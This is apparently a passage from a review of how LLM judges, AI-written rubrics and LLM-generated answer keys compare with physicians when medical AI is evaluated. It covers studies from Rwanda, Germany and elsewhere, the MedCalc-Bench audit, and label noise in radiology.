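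The most detailed comparison of this kind comes from Rwanda, where community health workers wrote questions to simulate requests for clinical advice. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, five LLMs and local clinicians answered the questions. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) then compared how LLM judges and clinicians graded the answers to 524 of them.

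Six general practitioners from Butaro District Hospital did the human grading in two teams, each with two graders and a supervisor. The graders independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including medical consensus, omissions, irrelevant content, likelihood and extent of harm, understanding of local context and potential for demographic bias. They then met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point. The researchers dropped the 18 questions on which a team could not resolve its disagreements.

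The judges received the same rubric, four graded examples and an instruction not to reward length. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was at least 95% likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Tendency on the others | Change in the odds of a higher score for a longer answer |
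|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 | Mixed | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Too harsh on 8 | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Too lenient on 8 | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed | × 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | × 1.20 |

The last column compares answers that differ in length by one standard deviation. Across all criteria combined, the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro would give a higher score than the clinicians were almost six to one relative to parity, while for GPT-5 they were one to three. A hospital that replaced one of these judges with the other could see its safety figures change greatly even if the system under test stayed the same.

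Four criteria out of eleven also overstates how well the judges matched the clinicians, because equivalence concerns only the average score. A program that shuffled the clinicians' scores among the answers would be equivalent on every criterion, even though its scores would be unrelated to the answers. Agreement on individual answers was poor. Average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians had discussed their larger differences, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.32 may overstate how much worse the judges were.

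Combining the judges into a jury helped little. The best jury was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude 4.1 Opus alone. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose each judge's weight to match the clinicians' scores on these same answers as closely as possible. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight was equivalent on only one criterion.

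All the judges and juries failed at grading demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment of patients because of traits such as age, sex, ethnicity or poverty. The clinicians found some potential for such bias in the answers, but virtually every judge gave all of the about 3,000 answers a perfect 5. Calibration can't fix this, because it would only convert every 5 into the clinicians' average score. Anyone who used these judges to compare systems would conclude that all the systems treat patients equally well.

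The results also depended on language. Clinicians and judges graded 108 of the questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and the rest in English. In Kinyarwanda, the gap between each judge's average score and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's gap also seemed to grow, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm it, and GPT-OSS came closer to the clinicians. MedGemma became more lenient and GPT-5 harsher, so no single correction for Kinyarwanda would work for both. The equal-weight jury hardly changed, presumably because the judges' shifts partly cancelled out.

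These results look much worse than those from HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria, according to Williams and colleagues. But the tasks differ, since HealthBench graders judge specific yes/no criteria and graders using the Rwandan rubric score broad qualities from 1 to 5. Matching physicians on HealthBench is also not very demanding, because the physicians often disagree with each other. The Rwandan study is probably the better guide for a clinic that wants general ratings of answers in its own setting, while HealthBench is probably the better guide for a developer who already has precise criteria.

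### Checking a judge one criterion at a time

If a judge can be good on four criteria and useless on a fifth, evaluators need to validate it separately on each. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI CONSILIUM* and try to put it into practice. They cite the Rwandan study and a larger multicentre study by Shi and colleagues (2026), *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*, in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. With so many physicians, a few unusual graders are unlikely to explain the difference.

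Bokov and colleagues had LLMs write second opinions on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians scored second opinions on 110 of the cases from 0 to 3, where 1 means a major deficiency and 2 a mostly adequate response. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the judge and searched automatically for the best instructions for each criterion, using 80 cases for the search and 30 to check the result. The table gives the judge's average error in points on those 30 cases, before and after the search.

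| Criterion | Best starting instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Management | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Use of the data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Prioritization of problems | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Clinical conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The judge's average error over these criteria and a ninth, on the choice of specialists, fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The average doesn't show that the judge failed to improve on safety, where its typical error was a full point, the difference between a major deficiency and a mostly adequate answer. With at most 30 cases for checking the judge, the small increases in error on safety and prioritization may be due to chance.

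The judge's average error on the clinical conclusion was 1.67 points, whereas a grader that gave every report 1.5 could never be more than 1.5 points off. The published figures include penalties, apparently for verdicts without a usable score, which may explain part of the error. Even so, the judge seems to have contributed little or nothing on this criterion.

Bokov and colleagues used the judge to score 3,040 reports on the remaining 190 cases. They conclude that the models reason well but struggle to turn their reasoning into a sound conclusion, and that safety is the next weakest point. The models may have these weaknesses, but the judge agreed least with physicians on those two criteria, so its scores are poor evidence for them.

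A judge's errors also vary by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and no unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on every task. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, and physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 reached only 28–30% on the same cases. But on emergency cases from a Boston hospital, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the physicians.

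Leniency also varied between sets of cases. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three leading models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but its scores on the landmark cases were 15 points lower than the physicians'. Correcting for the generosity measured on the journal's cases would have pushed its landmark scores even further below the physicians'.

### Judges that almost never decline

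Some grading failures don't appear when scores are compared, because the grader should have given no score. The German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues is useful for examining these failures because its graders could abstain. All ten physicians graded 200 of the questions, and usually two or three graded each of the other 3,600. Every question had five AI answers.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict almost as closely as individual physicians did. Its kappa with that verdict was 0.694 on the 200 shared questions. The average kappa between each physician and the majority of the other nine was 0.709, and the confidence intervals overlap.

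The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GPT-5.4 Mini, the second-best judge, abstained on any of the 19,000 answers. Of the 800 answers to the hardest questions, a grader that abstained at the median physician's rate would have left about 110 for someone else to grade.

Kappa was well below 1, so the judges graded some answers wrongly, and they didn't indicate which. An evaluator who planned to send doubtful answers to physicians would have received none from the two best judges. Grading every answer may still have been reasonable, since the judges had the accepted answer in front of them. A model also has no specialty, so it may not have the gap in knowledge that could lead a neurologist to decline to grade an answer on skin disease.

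Two small models did abstain, on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but they were the worst graders, and their abstentions had little to do with how hard the questions were. Qwen3-4B abstained more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest. So just telling a model it may decline doesn't produce a useful warning. Evaluators could instead measure how often a judge changes its verdict when it grades the same answer again. In the German hospital audit, repeated runs of the same judge disagreed on roughly 6% to 10% of the sections in the error-detection test. This check would still miss errors that a judge repeats every time.

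### Length, style and authorship

Three of the five automated judges in Rwanda rewarded length much more than the clinicians did, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Length raised the clinicians' scores for the same answers only slightly, so the difference probably can't be explained by longer answers being better. All the judges except GPT-5 also penalized irrelevant material too little. Such material makes an answer worse for a health worker reading it on a phone beside a patient.

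Pakull and colleagues tested whether automated judges favor text written by physicians or by LLMs. They showed six judges pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by an LLM, then showed them the same pairs in the opposite order. The judges reversed their choice on 17% to 34% of pairs. If order were the only influence, each judge would have switched to the physician's text about as often as to the model's, but all six switched more often to the model's. MedGemma switched to the model's text on 32% of pairs and to the physician's on only 2%.

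The experts preferred the physician's summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The automated grader, gpt-oss-120b with graded examples, chose the AI's summary in 33.7% and recorded no ties. A hospital that relied on this grader would get a much more favorable view of how the AI compares with its own doctors than it would get from the experts.

Any bias a judge has towards its own writing can't be the main explanation here, because one of the six judges wrote the AI summaries and others preferred them more strongly than it did. Pakull and colleagues suggest that LLMs share a preference for the surface features of LLM prose. If so, neither a judge from a different developer nor a jury of models from several developers will remove the problem.

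Philipp and colleagues found signs that models favour their own work. Four of the five models that had both written and graded answers marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Judges also marked related models' answers correct more often in five of six comparisons. The top two models in the study were only 9.4 points apart in the physicians' grading, so a bias of this size could change which one ranks first. But the calculation doesn't correct for a judge's general leniency, so a judge that was too lenient with every model would also appear to favour itself. The Johannesburg study, where judges compared diagnoses with a specialist panel's, found almost no favouritism toward a judge's own developer.

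In Bokov and colleagues' test, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also a competitor. It came second for its final reports, 0.03 to 0.04 points ahead of the next model on a scale from 0 to 3, so slight favouritism towards its own reports might have been enough to put it there.

In Rwanda, the odds that clinicians gave an answer a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a fellow clinician had written it, a stronger tendency than any judge showed toward its own model family. The scores alone don't show whether this was bias or whether the clinicians' answers suited local practice better in ways that the judges overlooked.

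### Experiments that change one thing

In all these comparisons, the texts differ in many ways at once. Researchers can find out what a judge reacts to by changing only one feature of a text. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, with questions from general knowledge, science and mathematics. Each judge chose between a correct answer and an incorrect one that the researchers had made more attractive but no more correct. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge still chose the correct answer.

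| Advantage given to the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations and institutions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Tone and formatting had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, but invented authority misled it about one time in five. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the questions for the tone and authority tests came from the same collection, and the model was almost always right when the wrong answer merely sounded confident. Gemma's score of 51% is about what random guessing would achieve.

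None of these questions was about patient care, so the rates may differ for medical questions. The weakness still matters because LLMs sometimes support medical advice with references that don't exist. A judge that can't look up such a reference may raise the score of an answer that deserves a zero.

Medical evaluators can test whether an automated grader catches errors by planting them. They would take a letter that physicians have accepted and make one change, such as multiplying a dose by ten, deleting the "no" from "no known allergies" or removing the warning about when to return to hospital. The grader would then assess both versions, without labels showing which was altered. Any consistent difference between its grades must come from the planted error, and physicians only have to confirm that the change is dangerous.

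One of the healthcare studies in Li and colleagues' review came close to this, with altered medical concepts that sharply lowered a judge's kappa. The serious errors in the German letters arose naturally, which makes them more realistic than planted ones, but no one knows how many errors the clinicians overlooked.

Evaluators should report the detection rate for each type of error. Suppose a judge catches 95 of 100 wrong doses and 30 of 100 missing warnings. The overall rate of 62.5% is far from both, and it would rise to 82% if the test contained four wrong doses for every missing warning. A hundred examples of each type give a reasonable estimate. If the judge catches 90 of them, its true rate is probably between about 83% and 94%. Evaluators should also report the false alarms on the unaltered letters.

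### Why judges miss what clinicians see

At first sight, the average scores don't show that automated graders have particular trouble catching omissions. The Rwandan judges were stricter about missing information than about irrelevant information, and the German judge scored thoroughness lower than the experts did. These results are unexpected, because a grader can check a false statement directly but can notice a missing warning only if it knows the warning belonged there.

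But a judge can give a low score for thoroughness without having noticed an omission. A judge that always favors longer text will mark down complete answers along with incomplete ones, and may still give a good score to a long letter that lacks the one warning that mattered. Only an experiment with deleted warnings could show whether a judge notices omissions or just favors length.

Judges may also share gaps in knowledge with the models they grade. If a model learned an outdated dose from its training text, a judge trained on similar text may have learned it too, and will pass the answer. The Rwandan figures fit this explanation, since the judges agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians. The figures would also fit if the judges were sometimes right and the clinicians wrong. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that medicine often has no independent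 standard to decide between the two. A reference answer that specialists worked out from the full record partly solves this problem, because the judge no longer has to rely on what it learned in training.

Some information never reaches the judge. In Johannesburg, the judges' input didn't show that a patient was young. In Rwanda, the prompt contained neither national guidelines nor information about which drugs a village health post stocks. Williams and colleagues give an example from mental health, in which a user asks a chatbot for a list of tall bridges nearby. A judge given only this question and a correct list will pass the answer, but it might detect the danger if it were also given the user's earlier message about having just lost a job.

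Missing local knowledge doesn't explain everything, however. The judges gave every answer a perfect score for demographic bias but not for local context, where ignorance of Rwanda would probably do the most damage. Perhaps the models are trained to avoid openly prejudiced language and the judges looked only for that, while the clinicians noticed advice that a poor or rural patient couldn't follow. The study did not test this guess.

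### What newer models and better prompts have fixed

Critics can fairly object that many of these judges are out of date. The judges in Rwanda included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. The German hospital audit used only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patients' records to outside companies. The prompts were also fairly simple, and Williams and colleagues did not try to improve the judges before testing them.

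Newer models grade better in some respects. In the flashcard study, kappa with the physicians was 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.694 for its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. That closed most of the gap to the physicians' 0.709, although with only 200 questions the size of the gain is uncertain. The newer model was no more cautious, abstaining on none of the 19,000 answers, compared with 10 for the older model.

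On open questions, the gap between automated graders and physicians remains wide even for recent models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists compare pairs of AI answers to questions that had come up in practice, without knowing which system wrote which. LLM judges then made the same comparisons. They generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. The average correlation with the specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, the two best-aligned judges, and −0.07 for a jury of several models. The judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. Developers might still use such a judge to find the best of several systems, but they should not rely on it to tell whether an update made a system slightly worse.

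Juries brought little or no benefit in the other recent comparisons either. The best combination of judges that Philipp and colleagues found, a group of five, had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for its best member alone. The German hospital audit found no benefit from combining models. These results suggest that the judges' errors on open medical questions are too similar to cancel out.

Warning a model about false authority before it judges can prevent many errors. When Yin and colleagues added such a warning to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's share of correct choices rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the model to review its verdict afterwards worked less well. Of the 106 pairs that Claude had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In typical failures, the review identified the citation as invented but still upheld the verdict.

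But the evaluator has to know which bias to warn about. When the review asked only about "any systematic bias", the share of correct choices reached just 80.8%. Judges can also ignore a warning, as the Rwandan judges did with the instruction on length. Warning Claude Opus 4.6 about the order of the answers even made its verdicts slightly less consistent when the order changed.

Longer instructions can also make automated grading worse. When Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules for applying each criterion, every model's scores on the 1-to-5 scale moved further from the experts'. Graded examples worked better for most models on that task, but when the task was to find serious errors, examples of the same kind raised one model's sensitivity by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. No prompt improved any model on all three kinds of task. A hospital therefore has to test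 each combination of model, prompt and task on its own texts, and can't rely on a prompt just because it worked elsewhere.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on answers to patients' questions about surgery. As in other studies of narrow tasks, the judge did well, closely approximating physicians' classifications. The researchers do not claim that it is equivalent to a physician, and they warn that judges may be less reliable when a verdict is subjective, depends on context or bears on safety. Consistent with this, Bokov and colleagues' tuning produced its largest gains on factual grounding and management and none on safety.

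Giving the automated judges more context is the most promising remedy, though it has the least evidence. Williams and colleagues think Rwandan clinical guidelines, facts about local diseases and worked examples for the subjective criteria might narrow the gap between the judges' grades and the clinicians', but they haven't tested this. The clinicians' grades are public, so a test would need no new grading by physicians. The most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so regrading all 3,000 or so answers would cost roughly $360, or somewhat more with a longer prompt. If the judges still gave every answer a perfect score for demographic bias, researchers could rule out missing guidelines as the main cause.

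## Criteria and answer keys written with the help of AI

Automated graders have generally done best when physicians had already written precise criteria or a reliable reference answer. Writing these takes physicians' time too, and developers have begun to use LLMs for it. If LLMs do all of this work, no physician decides what counts as a good answer.

A rubric lets physicians judge a case once and reuse the judgment. Suppose a patient leaves a clinic with a new dose of a blood pressure drug, and a physician writes three criteria for the AI-written note of the visit. Recording the new dose has a weight of 6, recording the advice on when to seek urgent help has a weight of 3, and not repeating history that is already in the chart has a weight of 1. The score is

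score = 100 × Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is how fully the note meets it, from 0 to 1. A note that records the dose but omits the advice and repeats old history scores 60%. A note that omits the dose but meets the other two criteria scores 40%. With equal weights the scores would be 33% and 67%, and the second note would win. The weights therefore contain a clinical judgment, that the dose matters more than everything else together, and a program can apply it to any number of later notes.

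But the physician has to anticipate what might go wrong. A note that records the dose correctly but invents a penicillin allergy loses no points unless a criterion covers invented facts.

### Rubrics for 823 encounters

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, used this kind of scoring to test Hyperscribe, a product that turns the conversation in a medical visit into entries in the patient's chart. Of their 823 cases, 736 came from real visits and 87 were synthetic. The synthetic cases covered situations the real visits rarely included, such as serious mental illness.

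Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. An LLM used the rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. The final set contained 1,646 rubrics by 20 clinicians, with a median of five criteria per rubric.

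This test removes rubrics that rank the two notes differently from the clinicians who wrote them, but it is not very demanding. Repeated scores for the same note were usually identical, so even a rubric with arbitrary criteria would have had up to a 50% chance of ranking the right note higher. The clinicians had also seen both notes before they wrote the criteria, so passing shows that a rubric captures the difference between those two notes, but not that it would detect a new kind of error in a later one. Even so, only 3,060 of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics passed. Sometimes the two notes were too similar, and one reviewer complained of looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference". The clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what.

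Reusing rubrics saved a lot of clinician time. An accepted rubric took a clinician 17.7 minutes on average, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe and generated ten notes per case with each, so every rubric graded 70 notes and required about 15 seconds of clinician time per note. The median score was about 84% for the first four versions and about 95% for the last three, which used newer underlying models. The rubrics thus detected a substantial change in the product without any clinician reading the new notes.

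### How AI-written rubrics caught up with clinicians' rubrics

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each case from the same transcript and history. The 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total. At roughly 2 cents each, they cost around a thousandth as much as a clinician's rubric.

The researchers then ranked the ten notes for each case by their scores under each rubric and used Kendall's tau, as in the Johannesburg study, to measure how closely the rankings agreed. The table gives the median for each version of Hyperscribe.

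| Version | Median score of the notes | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the last three versions, the AI's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (0.42–0.46) at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38–0.43). Roughly two-thirds of this convergence came from a fall in agreement among the clinicians' rubrics. Between the first four versions and the last three, average tau between clinicians fell by about 0.12, while average tau between clinicians and the AI rose by about 0.06.

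Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to "ceiling compression". At least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%, and a rubric can't rank two notes that both have full marks. Many of the others differed by only a few points, so a small difference in how two clinicians weighted a criterion could reverse their order. Agreement fell because the scores were closer together, not because the clinicians had become worse judges.

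The researchers attribute the rest of the convergence to improvement in the AI's rubrics, but this is hard to reconcile with their method. The $14 paid for a single set of 823 rubrics, one per case, so the same criteria were apparently used to grade all seven versions, and only the notes changed. Perhaps the AI's rubrics had only ever picked up large differences in quality, while the clinicians' rubrics had also agreed on smaller ones, and only the large differences remained as the notes changed. The study didn't test this explanation.

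Even the earlier agreement between clinicians may be overstated. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on repetition, and the same LLM applied all the rubrics. Two rubrics could therefore produce similar rankings even if the people who wrote them disagreed about what mattered in that case.

The AI's rubrics also did not have to pass the test that the clinicians' rubrics passed. The clinicians had already picked the best and worst notes, so checking how often the AI's rubrics put them in the right order would take no additional clinician time, and the result would be easier to interpret than tau.

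Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the clinicians' work and employed or contracted four of the researchers, so an independent team should repeat the study with another product. The rubrics cover only documentation, so an accurate and complete note would score 100% even if the doctor had prescribed the wrong drug. The results therefore give little support for letting an LLM write the criteria for diagnoses or medical advice.

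Shah and colleagues recommend using cheap AI-written rubrics for routine testing and checking them against clinicians' rubrics. That seems reasonable for detecting when an update has made notes worse. A developer who gets a false alarm loses an afternoon, and the clinicians' rubrics can catch problems that the AI's rubrics missed.

### Other ways to divide the work

Mallinar and colleagues used AI to choose which criteria to apply. They had broken broad rating scales into precise yes/no questions, but this produced far more questions than people could reasonably answer, so they had Google's Gemini remove those that did not apply to each patient's query and the AI's answer. The shorter list halved grading time, and graders agreed as well as they did when medical experts had chosen the questions.

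Gemini's choices matched the majority of three medical experts only 77% of the time. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough, because agreement and average scores hardly changed. But these measures can't show whether the filter removed something important, since graders may agree perfectly on the remaining questions even if it drops the one about a dangerous drug interaction. A cautious evaluator would let the filter remove questions about diet or tone but keep every question about safety.

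The yes/no questions did detect a large loss of quality that rating scales often missed. The researchers had an LLM answer health queries for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and severe obesity. It answered once with each person's full data, and once with the key test results removed and an instruction to ignore personal data. An automated grader consistently scored the second set of answers lower when it used yes/no questions, but the difference was smaller and inconsistent when it used rating scales.

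*LiveMedBench* leaves much more to AI. Every week, software collects patients' questions and verified physicians' replies from online medical communities. One LLM extracts the advice, and another compares it with guidelines and research and discards the case if any of the advice contradicts them. A small LLM then turns the remaining advice into criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise foreseeable mistakes, such as recommending antibiotics for a viral infection. The collection has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, and no physician had to write the criteria.

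Two physicians checked 292 criteria from 50 cases; one approved 96% of them and the other 91%. This is a good result for such a small model, but cases in the collection average six criteria each. If the errors were independent, about 22% of cases with six criteria would contain at least one bad criterion by the first physician's standard, and 43% by the second's. It is also easier to approve the criteria on a list than to notice what is missing. A physician who replies to a stranger online may leave out a warning that seems obvious, and an AI answer that includes the warning will get no credit for it.

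Explicit criteria still seem to help the grader. On the same 50 cases, scores based on the criteria correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an LLM judge that gave an overall score. With so few cases, the intervals overlap (roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.5). The automated grader's F1 on individual criteria was 0.76, well below the 0.89 between the two physicians.

In ClinConsensus, the Chinese project, physicians did nearly all the preparation. Zheng and colleagues had 141 physicians produce 2,500 cases with 30 yes/no criteria each, and a second physician reviewed every case. The team then trained a judge on 52,209 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The judge is Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself.

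| Grader | Macro-F1 with the physicians' decisions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.777 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 |
| One group of physicians compared with the other | 0.772 |

The trained judge agreed with the physicians more closely than the two groups of physicians agreed with each other. The test used answers from 11 models left out of the judge's training, but apparently on the same 250 cases. The judge may therefore have learned how physicians tend to mark each criterion in those cases, which would not help it with a new case. A hospital that writes its own cases should expect a smaller gain until someone tests the judge on new cases.

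GPT-5.1 came last because it graded more strictly than the physicians. It marked 37% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51% and 54%. Switching between GPT-5.1 and the trained judge changed the models' scores more than their order, and four of the top five models were the same under both judges.

Even criteria that physicians write can be a poor measure of absolute quality. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% across the whole collection when graded by the stricter GPT-5.1. These scores don't show that the models are better doctors, because a busy physician writes a short reply and leaves out much that an examiner might list. All 30 criteria also count equally, so omitting an emergency warning lowers the score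 no more than omitting a courtesy. Zheng and colleagues therefore give an answer no credit until it meets ten criteria, about the physicians' average. They acknowledge that meeting this threshold does not show that an answer is safe.

The choice of cases affects the scores too. Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which answers from three LLMs had met more than half of the criteria. The remaining cases were hard for those models, so the scores probably understate how the models would do on ordinary questions.

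According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional also relies on physicians to develop a separate rubric for each of its 525 conversations between clinicians and AI models. Its scoring adjusts for answer length. The physicians' work on these rubrics affects the evaluation of every model tested, but the rubrics are expensive, and physicians have to revise them when medical practice changes.

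*GAPS* (2025) objects that hand-written rubrics like HealthBench's have no explicit basis in evidence. People decide which points to include and how much each is worth, without having to explain why. *GAPS* uses an automated system to derive criteria from clinical guidelines and the strength of the evidence behind them, which makes the criteria easier to trace and keep consistent. But physicians write the guidelines, and these often barely cover cases such as a patient with several illnesses or a clinic without the recommended drug. Guidelines therefore seem a good source of criteria for standard treatment but a weak one for exceptions.

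### An answer key with a quarter of its labels in doubt

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test of whether LLMs can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding or stroke, from a written case. Its developers used GPT-3.5 to match cases to 55 calculators and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then computed the answers with scripts. Anthropic reported MedCalc-Bench results when it launched Claude for Healthcare.

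*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) audited the 1,047 answers in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked each answer five times, with access to the web and the original working. At least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful error in 279 answers (26.6%). A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with the model every time.

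Next, Gemini recalculated every score from the patient's case without seeing the original answer. The researchers kept a new answer if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was very close. This gave 887 new answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini labeled the score in another 66 cases impossible to calculate from the information given. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

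The errors arose at every stage of the original work. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living patient could have. In another, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. A third question asked for a correction that applies when blood sugar is too high, but the patient's was too low. The best response would be to decline to calculate the score, but the original key would mark that wrong.

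Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the disputed cases, mostly without seeing either answer. The recalculated answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%), and the original answers matched in 10 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%). If the 50 cases are typical of the 286 disputed ones, about 229 of the original answers were wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true total could be higher, because the audit reached no firm answer for 160 cases and the physicians checked none of the 601 on which the two keys agreed.

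The new key also has errors. If it is wrong in 26% of the disputed cases, it contains at least about 70 wrong answers. The vote would not correct a systematic misunderstanding of a scoring rule, because all five runs used the same model. Each case also had only one physician, who could have made a mistake.

Some cases had no single correct answer. A patient's record may cover several weeks, and the question often did not specify whether to calculate the score on admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Rules also change over time, so the calculated opioid dose for patients taking methadone depends on which edition of the American guidance the physician follows. Question writers could remove most of this uncertainty by stating a date and a rule.

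Wrong answers in the key made good models look worse. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models of early 2026 on the 887 cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original key, and 16 to 23 points higher against the revised key. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the 887 cases are those on which Gemini's runs agreed with one another, and other LLMs may share Gemini's mistakes. But the physicians' calculations support the direction of the change.

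### Labels taken from radiology reports

Hospitals also use LLMs to produce answer keys for AI systems that read scans. A radiologist has already written a report on each scan, so an LLM can label thousands of these reports as positive or negative for, say, a collapsed lung. The hospital then compares the scan-reading system's results with these labels.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of errors in the labels. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the condition and that the scan-reading system is perfect. An LLM with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90% correctly labels the 1,000 positive reports but also labels 900 of the 9,000 negative ones as positive. The system correctly calls those 900 scans negative, but the evaluation counts them as missed cases, so the system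 appears to have found only 1,000 of 1,900 cases, a sensitivity of 53%.

This gets worse as the condition becomes rarer. The table extends the calculation and gives the apparent sensitivity of a perfect system.

| Patients with the condition | Label specificity 99% | Label specificity 95% | Label specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 17% |

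Missed findings in the labels distort measured performance much less when a condition is rare. If the LLM overlooked 100 of the 1,000 positive reports and made no other errors, the perfect system would appear to raise 100 false alarms among 9,100 negative cases, and its measured specificity would still be 99%. When 90% of patients have the condition, overlooked findings instead cause most of the distortion.

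These calculations assume that the labels and the system err independently, but a hard case could confuse both the radiologist who wrote the report and the system that read the scan. In one of Chavoshi and colleagues' examples, the system's true sensitivity was 80%, but the measured sensitivity could range from 62% to 82% depending on how much the errors overlapped. A hospital could therefore reject a good system or slightly overrate a poor one.

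Negations are a likely source of false positive labels. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, describes research in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in which an LLM labelled "No features of malignancy" as malignant. The newsletter doesn't report how often this happens, and current models may do it rarely. But reports on normal scans contain many such phrases ("no fracture", "no evidence of embolism"), so even occasional misreadings would create false positives, which matter most for rare conditions.

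A hospital can fix much of this without having radiologists read every report. In the example with 10,000 patients, a radiologist could check only the 1,900 reports that the LLM labelled positive and remove the 900 false ones. This takes less than a fifth of the work and would restore the perfect system's measured sensitivity to 100%. The radiologist could also read a random sample of the reports labelled negative to see whether the LLM also missed findings.

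### Why an error in the key does more damage than a wrong grade

If ten systems each answer 500 questions and a judge marks one answer wrongly, one system's score changes by 0.2 percentage points. Random mistakes in both directions largely cancel out over many answers. An error in the answer key can change all ten scores every time someone uses the test. Running the judge more often or adding more judges does not help, since they all mark against the same wrong answer.

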